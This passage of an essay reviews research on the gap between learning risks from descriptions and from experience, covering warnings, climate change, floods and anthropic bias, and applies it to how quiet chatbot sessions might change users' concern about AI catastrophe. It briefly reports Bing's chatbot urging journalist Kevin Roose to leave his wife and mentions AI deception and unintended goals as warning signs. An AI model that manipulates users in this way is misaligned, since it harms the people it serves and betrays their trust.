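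Barron and Ursino's second experiment is harder to fit into this account. Twenty-four students at the Technion made 100 choices between losing 3 points for sure and a 15% chance of losing 20. After every choice they saw the results of both options, and the researchers used a sequence in which the 20-point loss came up exactly 15 times. From the 51st round, the students also estimated the chance that this loss would come up next.

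In those later rounds they took the gamble 80% of the time, as if the large loss mattered little. Yet on average they estimated its probability at 27%, though they had seen it only about 16% of the time. A 27% chance of losing 20 points is an expected loss of 5.4 points, nearly twice the sure loss they could have taken instead. Fifteen of the 24 students both overestimated the probability of the large loss and chose as if they underweighted it.

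The experiment was small, and part of the overestimate could be noise, since guesses about a low probability have more room to be too high than too low. Fox and Hadar's students, who sampled freely and then estimated once, were also much more accurate. But Barron and Ursino's result is still one of the most useful in the literature for the question about AI, because they measured choices and stated probabilities in the same people and found that the two can be inconsistent.

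### When experience gives rare events more weight

Experience can also make people more cautious. Psychologists call this the hot-stove effect, after the cat that sits on a hot stove lid and then avoids even cold stoves. It happens because people stop learning about the things they avoid. A diner who gets food poisoning on a first visit to a restaurant may never return, and so never learn that the kitchen is usually safe. If the first meal is unusually good, the diner will probably come back, and later meals will correct the impression. Bad first impressions are therefore more likely to last than good ones.

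If the bad result was rare, the person ends up acting as if it were common. Hertwig and Wulff mention research on people who lived through economic shocks such as the Great Depression and took fewer financial risks afterwards. But the same habit can make people neglect a rare event if the event is good. Someone who tries an option that usually pays nothing and occasionally pays a lot may give up before the first win. The effect depends on people not seeing the result of the option they didn't choose, so it can't explain Barron and Ursino's second experiment, in which the screen always showed both results.

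Extreme outcomes may get extra weight, too. In experiments by Ludvig and Spetch, people learned about coloured doors by opening them. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave 0 or 40 with equal probability. Two more doors took points away in the same way. People were more willing to gamble for gains than for losses, which would make sense if the win of 40 and the loss of 40 had an outsized influence on them.

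Sampling error can't account for this, since the risky doors paid the better outcome very close to half the time. Recency is also an unlikely explanation, because the pattern was the same in a second experiment where people learned about the doors first and then chose without seeing any more results. Ludvig and Spetch suggest that people remember the biggest wins and losses best, but they did not test this directly. Hertwig and Wulff cite other experiments in which extreme losses, once experienced, had a disproportionate influence and made people more cautious.

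A catastrophe is both rare and extreme, so these tendencies have opposite effects on how much people think about it. Most people will never have seen one and may give it little thought, while the few who have been through one, or something close to it, may think about it a great deal.

Relying on recent results also makes people too relaxed about a rare risk most of the time and too worried just after something has gone wrong. Suppose someone judges a 10% risk by the last five results alone. About 59% of the time, those five will not include the rare event, and the person will ignore the risk. The other 41% of the time, the event will make up at least a fifth of the results they remember, which is at least twice its true rate.

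Hertwig and Wulff describe a study that found a similar pattern in young drivers who had been in a severe collision. For about two months afterwards, the drivers made fewer rapid starts, hard stops and sharp turns. In the third month their risky driving increased again, though not to its earlier level, perhaps because they had driven safely for a while. The same can happen to whole communities over a much longer period. A study of 1,300 settlements that had experienced major floods found that people moved to safer ground after a flood, but that the second generation moved back towards the river.

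## When a warning meets a record of safe experience

Most of the experiments so far gave people either a description or experience. Outside the laboratory, people usually have both, and the two often conflict. Nearly 800,000 people live in the danger zone around Mount Vesuvius, despite warnings from volcanologists and offers of cash to move. Most have never seen an eruption, because the last one was in March 1944.

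Hertwig and Wulff use a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace to show how reassuring such a record can be. After n safe days in a row, and with no other information, the probability that the next day will also be safe is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

For someone who has lived there for 20 years, n is about 7,305, and the rule gives a probability above 99.9% that tomorrow will be safe. The probability that the next m days will all be safe is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1), so the chance of another 20 years without an eruption is only about 50%. The resident's record therefore gives little reason to feel safe about a long-term decision such as buying a house.

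### Four states of knowledge

Hertwig and Wulff sort people by whether they have a description of a risk, experience of it, both or neither. They use research on the description–experience gap to suggest how people in each group will respond. They call this an "exercise in extrapolation", since most of the evidence comes from studies of gambles.

A first-time parent reading about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine has only a description to go on. Hertwig and Wulff expect this parent to give the vaccine's rare side effects too much weight, but that depends largely on what else the description contains. Rubella can harm an unborn child, and the risk after exposure is higher without the vaccine (320 to 1,800 in 10,000) than with it (3 to 54 in 10,000). A parent who reads about both the side effects and the harm from rubella may overweight both, and then the side effects no longer stand out.

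A doctor who relies only on past patients has experience of the risks but no description of them. Hertwig and Wulff expect such a doctor to give rare harms too little weight, unless a bad case has set off the hot-stove effect, in which a bad outcome leads people to avoid an option and so stop learning about it.

When the first reports of COVID-19 appeared, researchers in Wuhan had neither statistics on the disease nor experience of it. Hertwig and Wulff say that research on the description–experience gap has nothing to offer in such cases. People have to reason by analogy, for instance by asking whether a new virus is more like a common cold or MERS, the coronavirus that caused an outbreak in South Korea in 2015.

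Most people who think about AI risk have both read about it and had their own experience with AI. They are in a similar position to someone who has read about syphilis and had unprotected sex without catching it. The disease is rare, with 10.8 cases per 100,000 Americans in 2018. Even if a single encounter with an infected person always passed it on, someone choosing partners at random would need 6,418 partners to have an even chance of infection. The warning is correct, but almost everyone's experience seems to contradict it. Hertwig and Wulff think that in such conflicts experience usually influences people more than the warning does, though a warning has more influence if it comes early and is simple.

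They also describe how calmly South Koreans react to North Korean weapons tests. Between 1984 and March 2020, North Korea carried out 147 missile tests and six nuclear tests, none of which led to an attack. Yet South Korea responded to COVID-19 faster than most countries, and many observers attribute this to the frightening MERS outbreak five years earlier. The comparison is only suggestive because the two threats differ in many other ways. But it shows that people can be relaxed about one danger and alert to another.

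### The same warning, early and late

*The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact* (Barron, Leider and Stack, 2008) tested whether a warning works less well on people who have already taken the risk safely. Participants chose 100 times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 10 cents. The other had a 999 in 1,000 chance of paying 13 cents and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Before they started, some participants read a warning that gave the size and probability of the loss. The others read it after 50 rounds, with an added line explaining that the risk had been there from the beginning.

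By the last 50 rounds, everyone had read the same warning. If people combined information according to probability theory, its timing would not matter. Fifty safe rounds also should not have done much to discredit it. If the warning is true, the chance of 50 safe results in a row is 0.999^50, or about 95%. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the warning was true and that there was no risk at all should still give the warning a 49% chance of being true after 50 safe results.

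In the first version of the experiment, with 62 people, those warned late took the risky option 19 percentage points more often in the last 50 rounds than those warned early. The difference was not statistically significant, and it may have arisen because people who read the warning early pressed the risky button less and so saw fewer of its good results. In the second version, 67 people saw after every round what both buttons had paid. Those warned early took the risky option 53% of the time, compared with 80% for those warned late.

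Barron and colleagues had to exclude the few participants who saw the $15 loss, so they ran a third version in which nobody learned of any loss until the end. With all 46 participants included, the figures were 46% and 71%.

Habit explained part of the difference. People tended to repeat their recent choices, and those warned late had just spent 50 rounds mostly pressing the risky button. Barron and colleagues estimate that this history explained about 80% of the difference immediately after the late warning, but almost none of it by the final round. Over the last 50 rounds as a whole, it explained between 10% and 30%. The rest came from a lasting difference in willingness to take the risk.

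The early warning seems to have worked only because people were making decisions when they read it. In a fourth version, 60 participants watched results from both buttons for the first 50 rounds, with no money at stake, before they began choosing. The timing of the warning no longer made a significant difference. An experiment this small could have missed a modest effect, but even those who read the warning first later took the risky option 77% of the time. Watching 50 safe results seems to have weakened the warning they had already read.

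Barron and colleagues described both options in full to 50 other people, who had to commit to 100 rounds in advance. Only about a quarter preferred the risky option, which paid more on average (about 11.5 cents, against 10) but carried a 9.5% chance of at least one $15 loss over the 100 rounds. An early warning therefore brought people closer to the choice they would have made with full information, although one could argue from the average payoffs that the late group made the better choice. People who read the early warning in the second and third versions still took the risk about twice as often as the 50 who read full descriptions, so safe experience probably weakened the early warning as well.

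Similar patterns occur outside the laboratory. In 1995 the US Food and Drug Administration ordered its strongest type of warning for cisapride, a drug for digestive problems. Use then fell by 17% among new patients but rose by 2% among existing ones. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because existing patients knew that the drug helped them and had not made them ill, so they had a better reason to keep taking it than new patients had to start.

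All of these results concern what people did, and a person can keep taking a risk without believing it is small. Barron and colleagues mention one survey of beliefs, in which people who had drunk alcohol gave lower estimates of the chance that drinking would lead to a car accident than people who had never drunk did. Safe experience may have lowered their estimates, or people who already thought the risk was low may have been more willing to drink.

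### Feedback after a full description

The warning in the 2008 experiment described the loss, but people had to discover the ordinary payoffs for themselves. In the 2017 study *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, Erev, Ert and colleagues gave people a complete description and kept it on the screen. The 125 participants, all students in Israel, worked through 30 problems and made 25 choices in each. They saw no results for the first five choices in a problem. After each later choice, they saw what both options had paid.

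In one problem, the students could lose 1 for sure or take a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. The expected loss is the same either way. Before seeing any results, they chose the gamble 48% of the time. In the first five rounds with feedback, they chose it 63% of the time, and the rate stayed between 62% and 64% until the end.

The students already knew the odds, so the results gave them no new information. Ignorance of the loss can't explain the change either, because the loss was on the screen throughout and about 64% of the students should have seen it happen at least once in 20 rounds. Feedback also didn't simply make people bolder, because the share choosing the gamble fell from 39% to 29% when the choice was between winning 1 for sure and a 1-in-20 chance of winning 20. In both problems, people moved towards the option that gives the better result most of the time.

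Erev's later summary, *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, describes the loss problem as a reversal, after which most people behave as if they believe "it won't happen to me". This slightly overstates the result. The students were almost evenly split at the start, so feedback had no strong fear of the loss to reverse. The experiment does show that a few rounds of results can create a clear preference for the gamble, even when people have the exact odds in front of them.

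This effect has limits. In another problem, the students could take 19 for sure or accept a gamble with a 90% chance of winning 20 and a 10% chance of losing 20. The gamble usually gives the better result, but it pays only 16 on average. Feedback raised the share choosing it from 13% to 21%, so most students still refused it.

Tomás Lejarraga and Cleotilde Gonzalez (2011) went further and concluded that people ignore descriptions once they have experience, because people who had both behaved much like people with experience alone. Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2016) question this inference in *Incorporating conflicting descriptions into decisions from experience*. If the description and the experience contain the same information, someone who uses both may behave exactly like someone who uses only one.

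They solved this by making some of the descriptions wrong. In their first experiment, 172 people online chose between 2 points for sure and a chance of winning 5. For some, the label on the risky button gave the chance as 80% when it was really 20%, and for others it was the reverse. The researchers had warned everyone in the instructions that actual results might differ from the labels.

Experience influenced people's choices more than the labels did, but the labels still had some influence after many rounds. People with misleading labels earned an average bonus of 67 cents, compared with 73 cents for people with no labels and 74 cents for people with accurate ones. If the people with misleading labels had ignored them, they should have earned about as much as people with none.

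Shlomi (2014), in *Subjective integration of probabilistic information from experience and description*, found a similar imbalance in estimates. People estimated the percentage of red balls in a bag after watching a series of draws from it and reading a summary of a second sample. Most gave more weight to the draws they had watched, though some favoured the summary. People may therefore also favour experience when they estimate probabilities, at least when both sources provide the same kind of evidence about the same bag.

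### Climate change as a precedent

Climate change is the closest large-scale example of a risk that experts described for years while most people saw little sign of it in their daily lives. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), Elke Weber, a psychologist who worked on the 2004 experiment, used research on the gap to explain why the public was so calm.

It starts from the claim that people take precautions mainly when they are worried. Suffering harm themselves worries people much more than reading statistics does, because fear comes automatically while statistics take effort and training to use. In 2006, however, few people had suffered serious harm that they could attribute to global warming. Even farmers and fishermen, who depend on the weather, might not have seen enough to become alarmed.

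When harm is rare, experience usually makes people less cautious. Weber cites two experiments in which people chose between $9 for sure and a 90% chance of $10. Of the people who saw the odds in a pie chart, 72% took the sure $9, compared with 24% of those who learned the odds by drawing cards.

That left the statistics, which Weber argues were unlikely to frighten anyone because they described a gradual change in the distant future. People might imagine they could escape it by moving from Miami to Vancouver. Climate scientists were more worried because some had seen the effects in the Arctic or on Pacific islands, and because they had better data and were used to relying on it.

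Part of this is hard to reconcile with the experiments on gambles. People in those experiments who read about a rare loss usually give it too much weight, which suggests that descriptions of climate disasters should have alarmed the public. Weber acknowledges the problem and notes that people sometimes ignore a described risk altogether, for example when they turn down subsidised flood insurance. Weber suggests, only as an idea for future research, that whether people overweight a risk or ignore it may depend on how much they dread it.

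Descriptions can cause worry when they concern something specific and close. In a study that Weber cites, Argentine farmers considered the same planting decisions twice, the second time with a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. The forecast made them more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political risk had not changed.

Weber's argument implies that people will become much more concerned once climate change harms them. Weber expected this to correct the public's lack of concern, though possibly too late to prevent the damage. A footnote adds the important condition that people must believe warming caused the harm.

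### What happened when the weather got worse

Many later studies bear on this prediction, and most compare people who have been through heat, floods or other extreme weather with people who haven't. This comparison tests whether harm raises concern, but not whether years of safe experience had kept concern low.

*A meta-analysis of the relationship between climate change experience and climate change perception* (Xia, Ye and colleagues, 2022) combined 302 results from 70 articles, covering 351,378 people in 12 countries. The average correlation between experience of weather such as floods or heat waves and views on climate change was small, at 0.098 (95% confidence interval 0.061 to 0.135). If half of a population had been through a flood or heat wave and half were worried about the climate, a correlation of 0.1 would mean that 55% of those with the experience were worried, compared with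 45% of those without it. Simpler statistical models gave lower averages, between 0.054 and 0.063.

| Type of experience | Number of results | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| General hazards | 20 | 0.153 |
| Unusual temperatures | 97 | 0.10 |
| Drought | 39 | 0.044 |
| Flood | 22 | 0.036 |
| Heat wave | 16 | Not clearly above zero |
| Wildfire | 2 | Not clearly above zero |

The analysis includes only two results for wildfires, so it can't show much about them. The figure for general hazards is hard to interpret because some of the studies in that group asked people about their "personal experience with climate change", and someone who does not believe in climate change is unlikely to report any.

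The same problem affects much of this research. Xia and colleagues found that correlations were about 0.12 higher when people reported their own experience than when researchers used outside records such as temperature data. Correlations were about 0.15 lower in studies of people who had been directly exposed to an event. If personal harm causes alarm, these correlations should have been among the highest. Xia and colleagues also found signs that studies with weak results were less likely to be published, so the true average may be below 0.098.

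Correlations are higher in self-reports partly because beliefs affect what people say they have experienced. *The Role of Personal Experience and Prior Beliefs in Shaping Climate Change Perceptions* (Sambrook, Konstantinidis and colleagues, 2021) reviews the evidence. After a 2010 heat wave in the United States, a national survey asked people whether their summer had been warmer than normal. In the places affected, people who doubted or dismissed climate change were 27% less likely to say that it had. Comparing reported heat with belief in climate change would therefore show a correlation even if the heat had changed nobody's mind.

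Psychologists often explain such results as motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence to keep the beliefs they prefer. Sambrook and colleagues note that some researchers now question this explanation. People may instead be trying to reach an accurate conclusion but disagree about which sources to trust. Under either explanation, what people report experiencing is a poor measure of what happened to them.

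Political views and values also predict beliefs about climate change better than experience does. Hornsey, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change*, reached this conclusion from 25 polls and 171 academic studies in 56 nations. The blog Informed Comment (2025) described a global survey in which countries with more exposure to disasters mostly showed no greater support for climate policy. Exposure to wildfires was a partial exception, but its link to support disappeared once the researchers accounted for land area and overall belief in climate change. Comparisons between countries can easily miss changes among the people a disaster hit.

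Some of those people do seem to become more concerned. In a Norwegian study that Sambrook and colleagues describe, people who had suffered damage from an event such as a flood or landslide were 40% more likely to be concerned about climate change. But an early British study found no difference between flood victims and others. Many people in that study saw flooding as separate from climate change and blamed local causes such as the resurfacing of roads. After severe floods in Britain in the winter of 2013–14, victims reported feeling more threatened by climate change, but only those who thought it had caused the floods supported action to limit it.

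## What the gap predicts for chatbot users

People who have lived through a flood have experienced the kind of harm that climate warnings describe. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so a chatbot user is more like a resident of the danger zone around Vesuvius, who has a warning and a long record of nothing happening. To get a prediction about chatbot users from research on gambles, one first has to decide what corresponds to each part of the experiment. The most direct mapping is this:

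| In the experiments | In the analogy |
|---|---|
| One draw from a button | One session with a chatbot |
| The common outcome | A useful or at least harmless answer |
| The rare event | A catastrophe caused by AI |
| The written description | An essay on AI risk |
| The choice that counts | What the person then does about AI, such as relying on it more or supporting limits on it |

Trying out a chatbot for an evening resembles the sampling paradigm, because the person can explore with little at stake before deciding anything. Using one every day at work is closer to the partial-feedback design, in which every draw is also a real choice. The gap appeared in both designs, so the prediction does not depend on which comparison is better.

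The choice has the same form as Problem 3 in the 2004 experiment, where people chose between accepting a small sure loss and risking a much larger one. Here the sure loss would be giving up some of the benefits of AI, for example by accepting slower development, and the gamble would be carrying on as before.

### The predicted direction

Someone who has read about AI catastrophe but never used a chatbot is relying only on description. If the mapping holds, this person should give a catastrophe more weight than its probability warrants. For a reader who puts the probability at 5%, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers, the 1992 formula for losses gives a decision weight of about 11%. The prediction doesn't apply to readers whose estimates are above about 38%, where the formula gives weights lower than the probabilities. A reader who puts the probability at 50% would give a catastrophe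 a weight of about 45%.

The gap predicts that a regular user who has read nothing about the risk will make the opposite mistake and give it too little weight, like the doctor who relies only on past patients. In the experiments, sampling for longer usually helps, because the rare event eventually turns up. Using a chatbot for longer would not help, because after 1,000 sessions the user would still have seen no catastrophe.

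Many people have both read about the risk and used a chatbot. The mapping predicts that the warning's effect on them will fade as uneventful sessions accumulate. Hertwig and Wulff report a suggestion that this kind of fading is a key reason why workplace injuries continue despite warnings, regulations and protective equipment. Workers who are warned that noise damages hearing go on to work shifts that seem to do no harm, and ignoring the warning often makes the work faster and more comfortable. Someone who saves an hour a day with a chatbot has a similar incentive to stop thinking about the essay.

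If this carries over to AI, the same essay should affect a person who has never used a chatbot more than someone who has used one daily for a year. The essay might also have more effect on people who read it before they start using chatbots, since people in the warning experiment took fewer risks when the warning came early.

This prediction is the reverse of a popular claim about chatbots. In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a pattern in which people try a newly released model such as GPT-4, and many who weren't worried about existential risk from AI become much more worried. Carlsmith has seen the pattern in himself but gives no figures for how common it is. If it is common, then either the mapping is wrong or something about using a new model outweighs the calming effect of quiet sessions.

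Even if we accept the mapping, we can't infer from the experiments how far a user's estimate should fall, because the gap is a difference in choices, not in stated probabilities. A user could keep saying "10%" for years while becoming less willing to give anything up to avoid the risk.

### What 500 quiet sessions should do to a belief

Whether a quiet record should lower a stated probability is a question for Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a belief after new evidence. The rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is if the belief is true than if it is false:

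new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause a catastrophe. The user also thinks that a session has a 0.001 chance of showing a warning sign, such as an attempt to deceive, if this belief is true, and a 0.0005 chance if it is false. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the sessions as independent. A quiet session then has a probability of 0.999 if the belief is true and 0.9995 if it is false, so 500 quiet sessions have a likelihood ratio of

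(0.999 / 0.9995)^500 ≈ 0.779

A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying those odds by 0.779 gives odds of 0.0865, which is a probability of 0.0865 / 1.0865, or about 8%.

At one session a day, a user would need more than 16 months of quiet sessions to justify this fall of two percentage points. Getting down to 1% would take about 4,800 quiet sessions, or 13 years. By these figures, a user whose estimate dropped from 10% to 1% within 500 sessions would have lowered it far more than those sessions justify.

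The result depends heavily on how often we expect warning signs to appear. If they were ten times as common in both cases, 500 quiet sessions would lower the estimate to 0.9%. Two people with the same record could therefore reasonably draw very different conclusions if they disagree about how often a dangerous AI would show warning signs.

A single warning sign would change the user's estimate much more than a single quiet session. With the original numbers, a warning sign has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the estimate from 10% to about 18%, and it would take nearly 1,400 quiet sessions to cancel that increase. Before starting, the user has a 76% chance of seeing no warning signs in 500 sessions and ending at 8%. In the other 24% of cases, the user sees at least one sign and ends at 16.5% on average. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 10%, the starting estimate.

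Carlsmith explains that people can often predict which way their beliefs will move, as long as a small chance of a large move in the other direction balances the likely move. For example, a scientist who doesn't believe in God should become very slightly more confident every moment that God fails to appear in a tower of flames. Similarly, people who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely should often expect to become calmer over time. Carlsmith discusses exceptions, but on this simple model, using a chatbot without incident should reassure most users a little.

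A quiet session should not reassure users at all if it is equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and an initial estimate of 10% is still 10% after 500 sessions. This is a bit like the early years of smoking, when, as Hertwig and Wulff point out, most smokers have the same experience, with no great cause for concern, including people who will later die of lung cancer. Carlsmith accepts that AI could also look fairly safe until shortly before a disaster.

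Anyone who takes this view has to apply it in both directions. If a warning sign is more likely when the danger is real, then a session without one must be less likely when the danger is real, even if only slightly. Carlsmith recalls someone saying in 2018 that they would accept evidence as a reason for concern but only theoretical arguments as a reason for comfort, a position that violates Bayes' rule.

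### Treating each session as a draw of the catastrophe

Laplace's rule of succession, which Hertwig and Wulff applied to Vesuvius, gives a very different answer because it assumes the catastrophe could have happened in any session. Under this rule, the chance of a catastrophe in the next session starts at 1/2, falls below 2% after 50 sessions without one, and reaches 1/502, or about 0.2%, after 500. Most of the reassurance therefore comes early, and a user who feels safe after a few weeks may be reasoning in roughly this way.

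However, the 0.2% is the chance of a catastrophe in the next session only, while the 8% in the previous example was the chance that one will ever happen. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of a catastrophe over the next 500 sessions, similar to the chance it gave the Vesuvius resident of an eruption in the next 20 years.

The rule's answer also depends on what counts as a trial. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in a region for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. The other treats each year as a trial and gets 11/21, or about 52%. A chatbot user could count sessions or days, and could include other people's sessions. If a million people had each had 500 quiet sessions, the rule would put the chance of a catastrophe at about 1 in 500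 million for the next session, but about 50% over the next 500 million sessions.

Sevilla and Erdil propose a version that avoids the choice of unit. After a period T with no events, the probability of none in a further period t is

1 / (1 + t/T)

They warn that this version also performs poorly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. Many people who worry about AI think they have such a reason, because they expect the danger to come from future systems much more capable than today's. For them, the Bayes calculation is the better model, because it assumes only that the behaviour of today's chatbot might be evidence of whether a catastrophe is coming, not that the chatbot could have caused one.

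### When an early session is disturbing

Some users do have a bad experience. In February 2023, a week after praising Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, the journalist Kevin Roose deliberately tested its limits in a two-hour conversation. It told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Roose wrote in *I'm deeply frightened by Bing's artificial intelligence after testing it. Here's why* (The Irish Times, 2023) that he had trouble sleeping afterwards. He no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with such models, and had begun to worry that they would persuade people to do harm.

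The mapping doesn't cover a disturbing chatbot session, because the only rare event it includes is the catastrophe. To add such a session, we have to assume that people react to it as they would to drawing a large loss. Research on experience would then predict a sharp rise in concern, particularly if the session came early, when it would be a larger share of the person's experience (20% if it was one of five sessions, but 0.2% if it was one of 500).

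A person's alarm after a disturbing session should depend on whether they keep using the chatbot. Weber attributes recency to a process in which each new outcome adjusts an existing impression. In a simple version, a quiet session counts as 0, a disturbing one counts as 100, and each session moves the person's alarm a tenth of the way towards that value. A first disturbing session would raise the alarm from 0 to 10, and 22 quiet sessions would then bring it back to about 1.

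People who stop using the chatbot would have no quiet sessions to calm them down. This is the hot-stove effect, and it could keep them alarmed for years. Hertwig and Wulff note that caution after a bad outcome is more likely to be temporary when people can't avoid the activity. If the same is true of chatbots, an employee who has to use one at work should get over a disturbing session sooner than someone who tried it out of curiosity and can close the account.

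Reactions to terrorism provide some evidence for this kind of adjustment to a much more serious risk. Yechiam, Barron and Erev (2005), in *The Role of Personal Experience in Contributing to Different Patterns of Response*, examined responses to repeated terrorist attacks. Local residents seemed much less sensitive to the risk than international tourists, and their sensitivity appeared to decline over time. The comparison fits the prediction but is not a clean test, because tourists can choose another destination more easily than residents can move house. Residents may have carried on as usual while remaining afraid.

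The decline may not be smooth, either. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* reports that after a gamble produces a rare win, people are relatively likely to gamble again on the next choice and least likely on the one after that. Their willingness then rises for about 15 choices before falling again. The paper also reports a wavy reaction to rare losses, but only when people see the results of both options. A user's concern might therefore seem to fade and then return for a while, especially if they keep hearing about other people's sessions.

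Weber also expects choices based on experience to vary more from person to person than choices based on descriptions, because they depend on what each person has seen and how recently. If that is true of chatbots, regular users could be calmer than readers on average and still include a small group who are much more alarmed. A survey of users the day after a disturbing session would measure their alarm but not its later decline. Roose's article has the same limitation, since it appeared within days of the conversation.

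## Where the analogy with choice tasks fails

The prediction that uneventful sessions make chatbot users less worried about AI risk depends on treating each session as a draw from a gamble. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the same fixed odds for people who read a description of the gamble and people who sample its outcomes, and anyone who keeps sampling will eventually see the rare event. Very little of this is true of AI, and the differences affect the prediction in different ways.

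### Choices and stated probabilities

The gap is measured in choices, which matters because choices and stated probabilities have diverged in some experiments.

Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, first reported the experiment in which 24 Technion students kept taking a gamble while estimating the chance of its large loss at nearly twice the true rate. They also ran two longer versions. In one, 40 students estimated the chance of a rare bad result at 22%, when it was 15%, but still took the risky option 81% of the time. In the other, where the rare result was good, 20 students chose between 2.7 points for sure and a 15% chance of 18. They estimated the chance of winning at 21%, which would make the gamble worth about 3.8 points, but took it only 23% of the time. All 20 overestimated the chance of winning but chose as if they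 underweighted it.

A single bad result can make people choose more cautiously while lowering their estimate of the risk. In the first experiment, students gambled 56% of the time right after the large loss came up, compared with 77% after other rounds. Yet they thought a loss was less likely right after one (18%) than at other times (28%).

Barron and Yechiam found the same pattern in a survey about suicide bombings, which had occurred on 71 of the previous 700 days in Israel. On a five-point scale, students rated their caution at 3.56 on the day after a fatal attack and 2.58 after a day without one. Other students rated the chance of a further attack at 2.21 on the day after a fatal attack and 3.52 after a day without one. The evidence is limited because different students answered the two questions, and all of them answered from memory. But if chatbot users react the same way, someone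 who has a disturbing session may use the chatbot less without thinking catastrophe more likely.

Researchers dispute whether these people contradicted themselves. Szollosi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, repeated the experiment with 412 students in Sydney and found the same averages. They argue that most of the students believed they could see patterns in the random results. Someone who expects the loss in 27% of rounds, and thinks they can tell which rounds those will be, should gamble in the other 73%. Their belief about the buttons is false, but they act consistently on it. Students who made no choices and earned money only for accurate estimates came closer to the true rate. In Barron and Yechiam's own data, students who gave the bad result a higher probability tended to gamble less, which also shows some consistency.

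A review by de Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues (2014), *Beware of black swans*, found that estimates are usually more accurate in the sampling paradigm, where people explore freely and choose once. Experience may also affect how sure people are. Camilleri and Newell (2019), in *Better calibration when predicting from experience (rather than description)*, compared people who read a summary of two options' past performance with people who saw the results one by one. Those who read the summary were overconfident in their predictions, while those who saw individual results were underconfident but judged more accurately how much the results varied. These experiments tested ordinary variation, not rare disasters, but they suggest that using a chatbot could make someone less certain about AI without changing their best estimate.

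Finding that heavy users state higher probabilities than other people would not refute the prediction, because they might still be less willing to accept slower development. A proper test would have to measure both the probabilities people state and their willingness to accept slower development.

### Different facts

Even in experiments on gambles, it is hard to give people who read a description the same information as people who learn by sampling. Aydogan and Gao point out that someone who has drawn 3 points every time can't be sure that the button always pays 3, whereas someone who has read the description knows it does. They solved this by having people draw every ball from the urn. Klingebiel and Zhu added a group who read descriptions of samples, which gave them the same limited evidence as people who had sampled.

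The way a text presents the same facts can matter as much as experience. De Palma and colleagues describe a study in which people read about a bet that paid $150 if a 12-sided die landed on 1 or 2. They chose as prospect theory predicts for described gambles. When the same bet appeared as a table listing the payment for each of the 12 numbers, readers chose much more like people who learn from experience. The table shows "$0" ten times, so readers attend mostly to the common outcome, as they do when sampling. If this explains the gap, an essay that described hundreds of uneventful chatbot sessions and one disaster might calm its readers much as using a chatbot would.

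Actual essays and chatbot sessions contain different facts, as Bengio's case showed. An essay may also explain how an AI system more capable than people could end up with goals that nobody intended. Asking a chatbot for recipes for an evening doesn't test whether that could happen.

Researchers could try to separate the effect of new facts from the effect of experience by pairing each chatbot user with someone who reads the transcript of that user's session. Both would see the same answers, but only the user would have asked the questions. The separation would be imperfect, because a reader absorbed in the transcript may have some of the user's experience. Hertwig and Wulff regard it as an open question how far watching what happens to other people works like personal experience.

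### Systems that change

In these experiments, a button's odds stay the same from the first click to the last, so each result is evidence about the next one. Chatbots change, so someone who moved from the first ChatGPT to GPT-4 could not use their earlier experience to predict the new model's behavior in the same way.

A record of quiet sessions should count for less when the system has changed. With the invented numbers used earlier, 500 quiet sessions justify lowering an estimate of 10% to about 8%. If 450 of those sessions were with an old model that is no guide to the new one, the other 50 justify lowering it only to about 9.8%. An old model is probably some guide to its successor, so the right figure would be between the two. Bad sessions should also count for less after a change. Kevin Roose's conversation with Bing in 2023 is better evidence about that chatbot than about later ones.

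Some habits that cause errors with fixed gambles make sense when the system changes. Relying mainly on recent results wastes information about a button whose odds stay the same, but it is a reasonable way to judge a chatbot that was updated last month. Szollosi and colleagues cite laboratory research in which people tended to assume that their surroundings were changing even when they were not, an assumption that is correct for AI.

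Hertwig and Wulff suggest that, to understand someone's experience of a risk, we should ask whether the risk is growing, how quickly, and how long the harm takes to appear. If AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, a user's safest sessions come first, and their experience is most reassuring just as it stops reflecting the current risk.

The mapping predicts that users will become steadily calmer. If people treat each major release as something new, they should instead become calmer between releases and lose some of that calm when a new model arrives. This would fit the pattern Joe Carlsmith described, in which people become worried after trying a new model. A simpler explanation, that the model's abilities surprised them, would also fit.

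### A catastrophe nobody can sample

When many people sample a gamble, some see the rare loss too seldom and others see it too often, so their average is about right. But everyone alive to answer a survey has seen no human extinctions, however high the risk has been. Pooling people's records would help doctors judge a vaccine, but it would not correct this bias.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, examine how this affects estimates of natural disasters. Suppose that a huge volcanic eruption has a probability P of happening in some period, and that humanity has a probability Q of surviving it. The chance that survivors will find an eruption in their past is then

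PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

In their example, the probability of an eruption, P, is 0.5, and the probability that people survive one, Q, is 0.1. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on only 50 of those. Together with the 500 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 550 planets with people, of which only 50, or about 9%, have had an eruption. Survivors who took 9% as the probability of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

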